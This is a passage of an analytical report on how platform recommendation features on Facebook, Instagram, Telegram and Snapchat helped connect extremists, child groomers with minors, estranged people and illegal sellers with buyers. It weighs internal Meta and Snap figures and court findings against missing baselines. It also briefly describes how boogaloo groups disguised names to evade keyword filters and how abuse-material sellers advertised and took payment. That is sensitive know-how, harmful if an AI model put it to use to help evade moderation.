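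Even with a low baseline, we still would not know how many joins the tools caused. Some of the 6,400 people would have found the same group a week later through a search or a friend. If 4,400 of them would have joined anyway, the tools caused 2,000 extra joins, which is a fifth of the total rather than 64%. The count can also understate the tools' effect. If a man joins through a recommendation and then invites five friends, Facebook may record those five as joining by invitation, even though none of them would have joined without the recommendation.

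The presentation concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". Whoever wrote it could presumably see how people joined other groups, so the conclusion deserves more weight than the percentage does. Also, 6,400 people would be a lot under either baseline, so a platform that wanted fewer members in extremist groups would have had reason to change the tools even if they treated all groups alike.

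When the press reported the figure in 2020, Facebook replied that it had fixed the problem. But in August of that year its data scientists told executives that about 70% of the 100 most active US civic groups, which focus on politics and related issues, were unfit to recommend because of hate, misinformation, bullying or harassment. One group, "Trump Train 2020, Red Wave", had passed a million members within two months of being created. According to Horwitz, the presentation attributed the growth of such groups both to passionate "super-users" and to Facebook's recruitment tools, which included invitations sent by members. It is therefore unclear from the presentation how many people joined through recommendations.

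### QAnon, boogaloo and militia groups

In 2019 a Facebook researcher created an account for a fictitious new user named Carol and engaged with whatever Facebook suggested. The resulting document was called "Carol's Journey to QAnon", after the conspiracy theory that Donald Trump and the military are secretly working to expose a cabal of powerful people. The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* reports that Facebook was recommending conspiracy theories to Carol within two days. After a few days Facebook was showing the account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*.

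Carol is a single account, and she didn't behave like a real user. Most people ignore most suggestions, and a user's existing friends and hobbies give the system other information to base its suggestions on. The test shows how quickly someone who accepted every suggestion could follow this route, but it doesn't measure how many people did.

An internal Facebook investigation in 2020 found that the ten largest QAnon groups had more than a million members between them, according to The Hill's *Internal Facebook investigation found millions of users involved with QAnon theory*. The QAnon groups and pages it found had over three million members and followers in total, though many people probably belonged to several. According to Nieman Lab's *QAnon Facebook groups are growing at a rapid pace around the world*, The Guardian counted more than 170 QAnon groups, pages and accounts on Facebook and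 Instagram, and Facebook was still recommending QAnon groups at the time.

In early June 2020, Facebook told Reuters that it would stop suggesting groups associated with the "boogaloo", a loose American movement whose members expect, and often prepare for, a second civil war. On 30 June it banned what it called a violent boogaloo network. Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook's Boogaloo Problem* found nearly 150 boogaloo groups active on 24 July, 110 of which had started on or after the day of the ban. Facebook had continued to recommend at least one of the groups, "frozen fans", until 10 July or later.

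Organisers knew that Facebook searched for words such as "boogaloo" and "big igloo", so they named groups after children's films, television networks and, in one case, Mark Zuckerberg's fan club. A keyword filter misses a group called "frozen fans", but a recommender can still find it because its members also belong to other boogaloo groups. The Tech Transparency Project used Facebook's recommendations to find many of the 110 new groups, which shows that Facebook's software could identify disguised groups that its moderators were missing. We cannot use these groups to estimate what proportion of all boogaloo groups Facebook recommended, because groups that it never recommended were harder for the researchers to find.

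Prosecutors accused three men of planning to take petrol bombs to a Black Lives Matter protest in Las Vegas. All three belonged to private boogaloo groups that the watchdog had reported in April, and one of the groups had posted instructions for making such bombs. Prosecutors in California charged Steven Carrillo with murder. He and an accomplice had used a Facebook group to discuss attacking the authorities. Nothing in these cases shows that the men found the groups through a recommendation.

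*Broken Promises*, by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, reports that Facebook often recommended other extremist or hateful material to people who visited white supremacist pages. In March 2021, seven months after Facebook had promised to act against militias, the watchdog counted 201 militia pages and 13 groups. The Independent's *Right-wing militias continue to recruit and organise on Facebook, watchdog report finds* says that Facebook directed users who liked certain militias towards similar ones. Engadget's *Over 200 militia groups and users are using Facebook to organize nationwide* reports a later count of about 200 groups and profiles. None of these counts measures how many members joined because of Facebook's suggestions.

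### "Stop the Steal" and its human inviters

One of the fastest-growing movements on Facebook did not rely on group recommendations. Its "Stop the Steal" groups falsely claimed that Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 US presidential election. Facebook had stopped recommending political groups before the vote, yet the first of these groups gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours. Horwitz reports that the company's algorithms did not promote it. Facebook removed the group on 5 November, two days after the election.

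An internal task force later studied how the movement had grown, and BuzzFeed News published its review. Invitations accounted for 67% of joins, and a third of joins were unprompted. Just 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the top group, 137 people had each invited about 500 others or more, and 88 of them were administrators of other "Stop the Steal" groups. Of those who had invited more than 100 people, half had been in contact with one another or had engaged with one another's posts in the previous month.

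The review does not attribute everything to organisers. About 82% of inviters had asked fewer than ten people each, which looks more like ordinary enthusiasm than a campaign. A Facebook spokesperson said its authors had never intended the review as a final document for the whole company and had shared it widely by mistake.

Friend suggestions may still have helped the heaviest inviters. Nearly three quarters of them had more than half of their friend requests rejected, which suggests that they were sending requests to many strangers. Facebook also introduced an hourly limit on users who added friends of less than three days to groups less than a week old, so some people were apparently making friends in order to invite them. The review does not report where they found these friends. People You May Know or the member lists of other political groups could have supplied names.

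The 67% and the 64% from 2016 can't show whether invitations matter more than recommendations, because Facebook was recommending extremist groups at the time of the earlier figure and had switched off recommendations for all political groups by the time of the later one. The later figure does show that motivated organisers can fill a harmful group very quickly without recommendations, at least during a national crisis that everyone is already talking about. Material from the congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, quoted by Just Security (2023), similarly concludes that poor moderation and inconsistent policies contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms did, though it calls the challenges from algorithms "not insignificant".

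### Telegram's similar channels

Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, had no recommendations of this kind for years. Its founder, Pavel Durov, wrote in 2023 that users received only the content they had subscribed to, so its channels were unlikely to amplify propaganda much. In November of that year, Telegram added a "similar channels" tab, which suggests up to 100 channels based on how much their subscribers overlap with those of the channel being viewed. If 600 of a channel's 2,000 subscribers also follow a second channel, the overlap is 30%.

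*Telegram's Toxic Recommendations Perpetuate Extremism* (2024), by the US civil rights organisation Southern Poverty Law Center, traced Telegram's suggestions from 300 English-language channels that promoted extremist ideologies in the United States. Using an account with no history, the researchers collected the similar channels suggested for all 300. They then did the same for the channels they had just found, for three rounds in total. This produced 28,049 channels and 221,250 recommendations.

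The channel that appeared most often, 564 times, was Zoomerwaffen, a neo-Nazi channel that encourages violence to hasten the collapse of society. Telegram recommended it to people viewing channels about international politics. Zoomerwaffen's visitors received suggestions for a channel celebrating the founder of the American Nazi Party and another called "I'm schizophrenic and I have a gun".

The recommendations also linked channels with different ideologies. The researchers looked for "bridges", channels that lay on many of the shortest paths between other channels. The most important was Disclose.TV, which has 382,000 subscribers and promotes conspiracy theories, including Holocaust denial. Its visitors saw suggestions for a white nationalist channel and for one that shared memes among "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sex. Someone who came for medical conspiracy theories could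 find two new movements on the same tab. Friend-of-friend suggestions on Facebook would rarely connect such movements unless they already shared members, as they evidently did on Telegram.

Even channels unrelated to politics can lead users to extremists, according to the study. Visitors to the official channel of the Catholic Archdiocese of Singapore got a suggestion for a channel linked to followers of Nick Fuentes, an American white nationalist. A cryptocurrency news channel led to Andrew Tate, an influencer who promotes male supremacy. The Southern Poverty Law Center does not say how common such suggestions are. All 300 starting points were extremist channels, so finding many more within a few steps is unsurprising, and not all of the 28,049 channels are extremist. The researchers would have needed to start with a random sample of ordinary channels to learn how often an ordinary user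 meets an extremist suggestion.

The Star's *Telegram pushes extremist groups to users* (2024) reports Telegram's response that users are "only presented with content they have chosen to engage with". This does not fit the feature well, because the tab leaves out channels the user already subscribes to and so shows ones they have not yet chosen. Someone who opens the archdiocese's channel has chosen to read about the archdiocese, not to see the other channels the tab suggests.

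Late in the study, Telegram removed the similar-channels tab from Zoomerwaffen, and the channel stopped appearing in the suggestions of channels that had listed it, though it could itself stay up. Telegram also leaves some channels without suggestions, apparently because they are inactive or very small. It has therefore had some kind of suggestion filter all along, but it has not published the rules.

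### Would they have found each other anyway?

Committed extremists look for each other, and did so before any of these features existed. On Telegram they compiled directories of channels, including one in 2020 for a collection of neo-Nazi channels known as "Terrorgram", and they used a section of Reddit to swap links. For *Understanding Telegram's ecosystem of far-right channels in the US* (2022), DFRLab started from 79 channels about US politics, collected 5,955 channels and chats in February 2022, and grouped them by the links and posts they shared. Distinct communities of like-minded channels had already formed, 21 months before Telegram began suggesting channels. The Southern Poverty Law Center collected its data only after that feature launched, so we can't use it to measure how much the feature added.

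Islamic State's supporters were not hard to find either. Waters and Postings found many of them with ordinary searches, and a determined recruit could have done the same. Some had listed "Islamic State" as their employer, so any sympathiser could easily recognise them.

But it took the researchers about six months, even though they were working at it. Waters then got dozens of names from one friend request. Suggestions save time even for people who would eventually have found supporters on their own, and a recruit who meets fifty supporters in a week is in a different position from one who meets five in a year. Directories also help only people who already know enough to look for one.

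There is also some evidence that obstacles affect even committed people. *Digital Decay?*, from George Washington University's Program on Extremism, analysed 845,646 tweets posted by 1,782 English-language pro-IS accounts between February 2016 and May 2017. Their activity fell, though unevenly, as Twitter enforced its rules against extremism. These people were committed enough to support IS in public, yet making it harder to post apparently reduced how much they posted. Some probably moved to other platforms, which a study of Twitter alone would miss.

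The "Stop the Steal" review provides similarly tentative evidence. After Facebook removed groups in that movement, organisers tried to draw their members into a successor called the Patriot Party. Only 1.1% of the members of "Stop the Steal" groups that Facebook had acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against. Facebook was restricting the new groups at the time, and the figure leaves out anyone who regrouped elsewhere. Still, it would probably be higher if most members had been determined to stay together. Both cases concern the removal of accounts and groups, not suggestions, so they bear on the objection only indirectly.

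The objection that people would find extremist groups without suggestions is weakest for those who were not looking for one. In 2020 Dan Chappel, an Army veteran in Michigan, was scrolling through Facebook when it suggested a group called the Wolverine Watchmen. He later testified that he was interested in guns and belonged to groups that supported gun rights, and Bridge Michigan reports that he thought this was why the suggestion appeared. The Watchmen turned out to be a militia preparing for civil war. In the Washington Examiner's *FBI informant testifies against men accused of Whitmer kidnapping plot* (2021), he recalls that the group "popped up as a suggestion post". He said he had not known it existed, so it is hard to argue that he would have found it anyway.

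Chappel had to answer questions to join the militia, a process he compared to a job interview, according to FOX 47 News' *Undercover informant Big Dan Chappel takes the stand*. He grew worried about the group's intentions, became an FBI informant and wore a wire while members discussed what prosecutors called a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer. The suggestion that brought him into the group therefore helped expose it. His case shows that a recommendation can lead someone from a lawful interest to a violent group in one click, and that joining doesn't necessarily change what a person believes.

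Prosecutors said the accused men had connected on Facebook, according to Michigan Public's *Alleged kidnap plotters used Facebook to connect and plan, prosecutors tell jurors* (2022). This does not show whether a Facebook suggestion introduced them or they had searched for each other.

On this evidence, suggestions probably matter least to organisers, who have other ways to find people, and most to people on the edges of extremist movements, such as the gun owner, the reader of news about Marawi and the new user who clicks on what she sees. Facebook could have checked by withholding group recommendations from a random sample of users and comparing the share who joined extremist groups with the share among other users. The difference would have shown how much the recommendations affected whether users joined, which the 64% figure does not show, but it would have missed the friends those users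 went on to invite.

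## Suggestions that lead offenders to victims

Two extremists who meet through a suggestion usually both want to know each other, but when a platform suggests a child to an adult who means to abuse them, only the adult knows the purpose of the connection. Much of the evidence about extremists comes from outsiders who set up profiles and watched what Facebook suggested, while most of the evidence about children comes from research and messages by Meta's staff, which the company had to hand over in lawsuits.

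### How following children becomes an "interest"

Instagram bases its suggestions partly on the accounts a user already follows, so an adult who follows six teenagers will probably see suggestions for more teenagers. The system has no information about why the adult followed them, and a swimming coach who follows a junior team produces much the same pattern as someone who intends to abuse children. Children also mostly know other children, which strengthens the effect because a search through one child's friends leads mainly to others of about the same age.

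In tests in June 2019, Meta's staff found that users who followed minors' accounts received suggestions for similar accounts, as well as photos of teenagers in Explore, Instagram's tab for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes these results. A jury in the case had already imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later advised Instagram, testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including when that interest was little girls.

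In *Testimony*, Norring (2026) gave the US Senate a packet of internal documents from such lawsuits. Bridgette Norring campaigns for stricter laws after her son died after taking a counterfeit pill from a dealer he met on Snapchat. One document describes a 2019 test in which Instagram's top suggestion for an account behaving like a groomer, someone who wins a child's trust to abuse them, was a minor, and staff recorded the cause as "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended."

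The ranking stage may add to the danger, because Facebook and Instagram both predict how the suggested person will respond. Suppose an adult is equally likely to send a request to either of two children, one who accepts 10% of requests from strangers and one who accepts 70%. A system that multiplies the chance of a request by the chance of acceptance will score the more trusting child seven times as high. Such systems could therefore favour the children who are least wary, though this is an inference from the ranking objective, not a finding by Meta's staff.

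### The June 2019 analysis

In June 2019, Meta executives received a report called "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram". The company used the term "groomers" for accounts that it had identified as behaving in a predatory way toward children. According to the report's figures in Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram suggested groomers follow, compared with 7% of those it suggested to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram suggested 2 million minors' accounts to groomers. The FTC's lawyers showed the report to a federal court on 6 May 2025, in their antitrust case, to argue that Meta had neglected safety on Instagram after buying it.

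The lift is the number of times more often something occurs in one set of suggestions than in a comparison set. Here it is:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{27\%}{7\%}\approx 3.9$$

Out of every 100 suggestions, a groomer saw about 27 minors and an average adult saw about 7. This is strong evidence that groomers were shown a larger share of minors, as Béjar described. It does not show that the system had detected the grooming itself, or how many minors the same people would have found without the suggestions.

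If Meta flagged accounts as groomers partly because they followed or messaged many minors, any system that suggests similar accounts would have shown them more minors. Age could also have raised the lift, because an 18-year-old's suggestions naturally include many 17-year-olds and the flagged users may have been younger than the average adult. A better comparison would use adults of the same age who followed just as many minors but had done nothing predatory. If minors also made up 27% of their suggestions, the system was responding to whom people followed rather than to anything peculiar to groomers, though the children would have been in the same danger.

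If Instagram had suggested minors to groomers at the same rate as to average adults (a lift of 1), minors would have made up only 7% of the suggestions to groomers. Assuming the number of children involved had fallen in proportion, Instagram would still have suggested about 520,000 minors to groomers in three months, about three quarters fewer than it did. To remove the rest, Instagram would have needed a filter that kept minors out of suggestions to these accounts altogether. It is unclear whether such a filter could have used Meta's flags at the time, because Meta may have flagged the accounts only while preparing the report.

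Norring's packet also quotes a line stating that 22% of the suggestions led to a follow request. It applies this rate to 2 million children and concludes that about 440,000 of them received requests from groomers. But this assumes that Instagram suggested each child only once. If it suggested many of them to several groomers, there were more than 2 million suggestions and more than 440,000 requests, and the number of children who received one could be higher or lower than 440,000. Some children will also have ignored the requests, so not every request led to a conversation. Still, if the 22% figure is right, groomers acted on more than one in five of these suggestions.

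The 2019 report also analysed 3.7 million user reports of inappropriate comments. About a third came from minors, and 54% of those, or roughly 670,000, reported an adult. Unwelcome contact from adults was therefore common on Instagram at the time, though these figures do not show how the adults had found the minors.

### Adults suggested to teenagers

Instagram's follow-suggestion feature, Accounts You May Follow, also suggested 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day, according to an internal audit from 2022. The audit is cited in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by a group of US school districts suing Meta and other companies over harm to students. A teenager who follows such a suggestion initiates the contact, so it would appear in the platform's data as something the teenager wanted.

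The audit counted accounts that might have broken Meta's rules on contact with children, not proven offenders. The brief doesn't make clear whether the 1.4 million figure counts different adults or suggestions. An Instagram document in Norring's packet equates 42% of the world's teenage users with 74 million people, which implies about 176 million teenage users in total. If the audit counted suggestions, and the day was typical, the average teenager would have received roughly three a year. If it counted different adults, the number of suggestions was probably higher. Some teenagers also received many more than the average because of their own connections.

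*New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports testimony from Brian Levine, who directs a cybersecurity institute and appeared as an expert on the contents of Meta's documents. Levine described about 8 million accounts that Meta knew had interacted inappropriately with children. About 31% of these accounts' friends were minors, and Levine said the account holders had found them through friend recommendations. Probably not all of these friendships began with a suggestion, since people also add friends by searching or because they already know them. To tell whether 31% is unusually high, and by how much, we would also need the share of minors among other adults' friends.

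The number of suspicious accounts is uncertain. The school districts cite a 2019 estimate of 3.5 million profiles that had inappropriate interactions with children through Instagram's private messages, less than half of Levine's total. The two counts may cover different apps, years or kinds of behaviour. Any percentage for "groomers" will depend on how staff defined the term.

### People You May Know

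Facebook staff tried to estimate how much of the harm came from People You May Know. In an October 2020 internal chat message quoted by the New Mexico court, an employee wrote that the feature "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram’s algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment*, which reposts Engadget's summary of a Wall Street Journal story, gives another employee's figure of 75% of all inappropriate contact between adults and minors. It adds that a 2021 internal document named the feature as a primary way children were connected to predators.

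Both percentages lack a baseline, as the 64% figure for extremist groups did. If People You May Know produced 40% of all friendships between adults and minors, for example, a friendship that came from the feature was six times as likely to be harmful as one that began in some other way.

Even without that baseline, the percentages are evidence that Facebook might have prevented many harmful connections, with fairly little inconvenience to families, by turning off suggestions between adults and minors. A grandmother can usually find her grandson by searching for his name, but an adult who has never heard of him has no name to search for. The 80% is probably closer to an upper limit on the effect than an estimate of it, because some offenders would have found children by other means.

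One employee asked how the company had "not just turned off PYMK between adults and children". According to the same account, staff recommended redesigning the algorithm to stop suggesting adults to minors, and executives refused.

### Reconciling the figures

Different documents give slightly different numbers for what look like the same findings, and the numbers do not all have the same legal standing.

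| Figure | Origin inside Meta | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Minors were 27% of suggestions to groomers and 7% to all adults | June 2019 report | The FTC showed it in court, as Bloomberg Law reported |
| Teenagers were 26% of suggestions to groomers | June 2019 document | The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes it in its findings |
| Instagram suggested 2 million minors to groomers in three months | June 2019 report | The FTC showed it in court; the school districts date it to 2023 |
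| 22% of those suggestions led to a follow request | Probably the same report | Norring and the school districts quote it |
| Instagram suggested 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a day | 2022 audit | The school districts allege it |
| People You May Know caused 80% of violating connections | October 2020 chat | The New Mexico First Judicial District Court quotes it in its findings |
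| People You May Know caused 75% of inappropriate contact | One employee's estimate | Press reports |

The difference between 26% and 27% matters little, since using 26% would only lower the lift from 3.9 to 3.7. The court's figure refers to teenagers and Bloomberg Law's to minors, so a few accounts of children under 13 could explain the gap. Rounding or two drafts of the same analysis could also explain it.

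The difference in dates matters more, because according to the school districts' brief, Instagram was suggesting 2 million minors to groomers as late as 2023. Bloomberg Law and PYMNTS, a business news site, both trace that number to the 2019 report, and Norring's packet also dates the 22% to 2019. Meta is unlikely to have arrived at the same two figures four years apart. The brief's date may come from a later document that repeated the old results. The 2 million figure therefore should not count as evidence about 2023, although the brief has other evidence for that year.

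Of the two employees who gave the 75% and 80% figures, one was describing connections and the other contact, which can happen without a friendship. They may have drawn on different analyses, and neither calculation is public. The safest conclusion is that some of Meta's staff believed the feature was responsible for most of the problem.

The New Mexico court made one finding in its own words, that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, when the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. It quotes the 26% and 80% figures in support without examining how staff calculated them, and it did not measure how often these recommendations occur.

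### What Meta knew and how it answers

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, described to a colleague how a stranger might look up a girl on Instagram or Facebook and send her a message or friend request. "That is where all the bad stuff happens," he wrote, according to the school districts' brief. The report with the 27% figure followed ten months later. At that point the suggestions still fitted the definition of an unintended by-product, since Meta had built the system to predict follows, not to find children for abusers. It became harder to call them unintended once executives had the figures, and harder still if they then rejected a redesign.

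According to *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024), Meta was cautious partly because it did not want to stop parents and older relatives from reaching younger family members on Facebook. A July 2020 document on gaps in child safety called this reason "less than compelling" and argued that Meta had sacrificed children's safety for a "big growth bet". The family argument is stronger for messages than for suggestions, since relatives seldom need an algorithm to introduce them.

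Meta has responded mostly by disputing the context of the evidence and pointing to its own efforts. It called the FTC's evidence "out-of-context and years-old documents" and accused New Mexico of using "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". Rosen testified that the whole industry faces these problems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026), Meta's lawyer argued at the New Mexico trial that the company had deceived no one because it had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards. This defense addresses the charge of deception but not the accuracy of the percentages.

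The company also told Bloomberg Law that it began restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018, and that in 2021 it introduced technology that stops these adults and teenagers from being suggested to each other. According to an internal document quoted by the school districts, People You May Know was still suggesting minors to potentially suspicious adults, and the reverse, until at least the end of 2023. Both accounts could be true if the technology covered only some features or missed many of the adults.

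### Snapchat's Quick Add

Snapchat's friend-suggestion feature, Quick Add, draws on mutual contacts, subscriptions and other connections that the company has not disclosed, according to the New Mexico Attorney General's *Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint for Abatement and Civil Penalties*. The complaint is part of the state's lawsuit against Snapchat's owner, Snap. It quotes many of Snap's internal emails, but the state selected them to support its case, so they warrant more caution than a court's findings.

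In May 2021 a Snap employee urged the company to "ringfence" minors to make it harder for predators to reach them through Quick Add and search. The employee thought Snap could separate minors from people outside their own networks without making the app much worse for them, and said this was probably the most important long-term task. Someone replied asking for better ways to measure success and wondering how playing defence would "help us unlock more growth".

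Snap announced in January 2022 that users aged 13 to 17 would no longer appear in Quick Add unless they had a certain number of friends in common with the person seeing the suggestion. The rule probably blocks many strangers, especially now that Snapchat searches mainly for people with similar embeddings, who may not share any friends. But it depends on a child's existing friends being safe contacts. If one pupil in a class has already accepted an abuser, the abuser has a friend in common with that pupil's friends in the class without belonging to their social circle.

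In May 2023, Snap's staff tested the experience of a newly registered minor. A tester who registered as a minor without sharing phone contacts began to receive what the staff called "random" suggestions after adding one or two friends. When testers added several adults, many of the suggestions were adults too. We would expect this when a system has little other information, since the first few friends supply most of the candidates. A single bad connection may therefore change the suggestions most for children who have just joined.

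Court cases show that Quick Add has introduced offenders to children. In 2023 a man pleaded guilty and received an 18-year prison sentence after Albuquerque police confirmed that he had raped an 11-year-old girl he met through the feature, according to a press release from the New Mexico Attorney General (2024). The girl was younger than Snapchat's minimum age of 13, and a rule for users aged 13 to 17 can protect a child like her only if her account gives an age in that range. In May 2022 detectives in the same area arrested another man on a charge of soliciting a child under 13 online, and the criminal complaint alleged that he had used Quick Add to find his victims.

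These cases are stronger evidence of an introduction than anything in the boogaloo prosecutions, but they don't show how often introductions happen. By November 2022, Snap's staff were discussing about 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, in which an offender threatens to release someone's intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images. They believed the true number was much higher. In Snap's research that year, more than a third of teenage girls and 30% of teenage boys had experienced unwanted contact. Neither the reports nor the research separates contact that began with Quick Add from contact that began elsewhere, so there is no Snapchat equivalent of Instagram's 27% and 7%.

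Drug dealers have also used Quick Add and other features "to reach teens on Snapchat they would never encounter in real life", according to an undated Snap presentation quoted in *Snap Inc. Under Fire in New Mexico's Unredacted Lawsuit* (Blake and Sunderland, 2024). Snap acknowledged in the presentation that some teenagers had died after buying drugs they found through Snapchat.

Snap has presented itself as safer than its competitors. In an early 2024 memo to staff, its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, admitted that Snapchat was "certainly far from perfect" but contrasted it with competitors that were "connecting pedophiles". If the emails in the complaint are representative, some Snap employees had by then been worried about a similar problem on Snapchat for nearly three years.

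### People with reason to stay apart

A suggestion can also endanger someone by recommending a person they already know. Former partners may have friends and an old workplace in common, as well as each other's phone numbers, and People You May Know uses all of these as evidence that two people should connect. Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner and removes him as a friend, but they still have 12 friends in common, each with 200 links. The Adamic-Adar formula doesn't account for why they are no longer connected, so their score would be 12/ln 200, or about 2.3, more than three times Carl's score with Lena.

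The journalist Kashmir Hill collected cases in which Facebook's suggestions crossed boundaries that people had tried to keep. In 2016 she reported for Fusion, a news site, on a psychiatrist who noticed that Facebook was suggesting her patients to her as friends. One patient, a snowboarder in his thirties, then showed her his suggestions, which included older and infirm people he did not know. She recognised some of them as her patients.

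One likely explanation is that the patients had the psychiatrist's number in their phones. If Facebook treated each uploaded address book as a set of links, all her patients would share her as a contact. With 60 patients, she would add 1/ln 60, or 0.24, to the score of every pair of them, more than three times as much as Lena's million-member group added to Ruth's score. The system would score the patients of a small practice like a small circle of friends. Facebook has not published how it weighs address books, so this shows only how such a suggestion could arise.

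These suggestions can cause harm even if nobody accepts them. A patient who recognises a neighbour in the list, and guesses why the neighbour is there, has learned something about that neighbour's health. In 2017 Hill reported for Gizmodo on a sex worker who kept her work off Facebook and used a separate name, email address and phone number for it. Facebook still suggested some of her clients to her real-name account. She had reason to fear that it was also suggesting her to them, which would have revealed her identity. Hill also reported on a man who had secretly donated sperm to a couple and later saw their child among his suggestions.

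These are individual accounts, and the people in them could not establish which signal led to the suggestion. People are also more likely to remember and report an alarming suggestion than the hundreds of dull ones. The cases cannot show how common the problem is, but they show that you need the cooperation of everyone who has your number to keep two parts of your life separate.

Facebook usually lacks the information it would need to filter out such pairs. A person can block a stalker's account, but only after finding it, and the stalker may open another. Facebook could ask users to list people they never want to meet there. This would help some users, but someone in hiding would have to give Facebook the name or phone number of the person they are hiding from.

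## Illegal markets and fraud rings

A seller of stolen card numbers needs strangers to find him, but only the ones who want to buy, so he can't advertise where the police or an annoyed bystander would notice. Closed forums and hidden websites keep him out of their sight, but customers have to know where to look. Friend, follow and group suggestions can bring customers to him.

### Why suggestions suit illegal trade

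Customers for an illegal product are few and scattered. If one user in 100,000 wants stolen card numbers, an advertisement shown to 100,000 random people reaches one customer and 99,999 people who might report it. A suggestion instead goes to people whose connections or behaviour resemble those of existing customers. *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network* (Horwitz and Blunt, 2023) explains that Instagram bases its recommendations mainly on patterns of behaviour, not on matching users to subjects, and that this works most reliably for communities with narrow interests.

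Buyers also help one another find sellers, even if they never meet. Suppose Hugo and Ivo follow the same three sellers, and Hugo follows a fourth. A system that recommends accounts that similar users follow will suggest the fourth seller to Ivo.

Both sides then have to decide whom to trust, since a cheated buyer can hardly go to court. SecureWorld (2019) describes a post by someone in a Facebook fraud group who had paid for stolen information and fallen victim to phishing, a trick for stealing passwords and other details. Mutual contacts listed under a suggestion offer some reassurance, because they imply that the stranger already deals with people the buyer knows. In the field experiment on triadic closure, a cue of this kind made people 35% more likely to follow back. We can only guess whether criminals respond the same way, and a swindler can collect mutual contacts too.

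Suggestions can also help a market regroup after a platform removes part of it. Suppose a seller loses an account, opens a new one and reconnects with ten surviving accounts that have 100 links each. A buyer linked to the same ten and the new account would have an Adamic-Adar score of 10/ln 100, or about 2.2. If the platform had removed nine of the ten accounts along with the seller's, the score would be about 0.22. If it had removed all ten, the buyer and the new account would share no contacts, and a friends-of-friends search would not connect them.

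### The 2023 investigation of Instagram

The most detailed evidence concerns the sale of child sexual abuse material. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation that drew on work by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media, and the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which researches crimes against children online.

The Journal gave the Stanford team a list of terms that sellers used. Stanford Law School's *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, a podcast with the researchers, describes the months of work that followed. Instagram had no general system for giving outsiders its data, so the team wrote tools that collected account details through a web browser. They also collected lists of followers by hand and put them into network-mapping software, which led them to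 more accounts. Researchers also set up test accounts to see what Instagram would suggest.

Stanford found 405 Instagram accounts selling what it called "self-generated" material, meaning the sellers claimed to be the children shown in it. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, thought most of the network was children aged 12 to 17, though some accounts might belong to scammers or impersonators. The sellers generally advertised on Instagram without posting anything explicit there. They delivered files through other services and often took payment in gift cards.

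Together, 112 of the sellers had 22,000 different followers, or roughly 200 each. Some of these followers may have been other sellers, police, campaigners or automated accounts rather than buyers, and the figure leaves out followers of the other 293 sellers. Current and former Meta employees estimated to the Journal that hundreds of thousands or even millions of accounts existed mainly to follow content sexualising children, a far broader category than people who pay for abuse material. Their estimate is not implausible, since Meta said it had removed 490,000 accounts for breaking its child safety rules in January 2023 alone.

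Test accounts that had viewed a single account in the network immediately received suggestions for apparent sellers and buyers, and for accounts that linked to trading sites elsewhere. After a test account followed a handful of these suggestions, Instagram flooded it with content that sexualised children. Thiel said a suggestions screen could easily show 40 or 50 sellers, and sometimes buyers.

The researchers saw Instagram making these suggestions, but the Stanford team found the 405 sellers mainly through searches and follower lists, so that figure is not a count of accounts Instagram suggested. Thiel said that tracing the follower lists had "a similar effect to recommendation engines", which makes sense because both rely on the same links.

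Thiel, DiResta and Stamos (2023), in *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), called Instagram "the key discovery mechanism" for these buyers and sellers. They blamed its recommendations, hashtags and the long life of seller accounts. According to CNBC's *Instagram's algorithms are promoting accounts that share child sex abuse content* (2023), they also noted that the recommendations allowed "account discovery without keyword searches". Sellers keep changing their vocabulary to get around blocks, but recommendations can still lead a buyer who doesn't know the current words from one seller to the next.

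Like the Carol account on Facebook, these test accounts had little other history for the system to use. One anecdote suggests that the problem could also reach ordinary users. Sarah Adams, a Canadian mother who discusses child exploitation on Instagram, visited an account that promoted incest, staying only the few seconds it took to report it. Over the next few days, horrified parents told her that Instagram was suggesting the account to them when they looked at her profile. Her visit may have been the cause. Or several of her followers may have visited the account, since one of them had sent it to her, and Instagram may have treated their visits as a sign that the two accounts were alike.

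Part of Meta's response to the Journal was that fewer than one in 10,000 posts viewed on Instagram contained child exploitation. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who directed the Stanford observatory, said on the podcast that this was the wrong measure. Counting views makes sense for hate speech, which most people don't want to see. But buyers and sellers of abuse material are looking for each other, and children come to harm whether or not anyone else sees the posts.

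### How other platforms compared

Stanford researchers found 128 accounts offering to sell abuse material on Twitter, less than a third of the number on Instagram. But Instagram had far more users, so Twitter may have had as many sellers per user, or more. The clearer differences were that Twitter recommended the accounts less and took them down much faster, according to Horwitz and Blunt.

Thiel said Twitter's suggestions differed in that they started with a handful of accounts related to the one on screen, then moved on to prominent ones such as that of the NBA, the American basketball league. Someone viewing a seller's account would therefore see accounts outside the network as well as more within it. But Twitter's system for recognising known abuse images had stopped working, and the company repaired it only after the researchers reported the problem.

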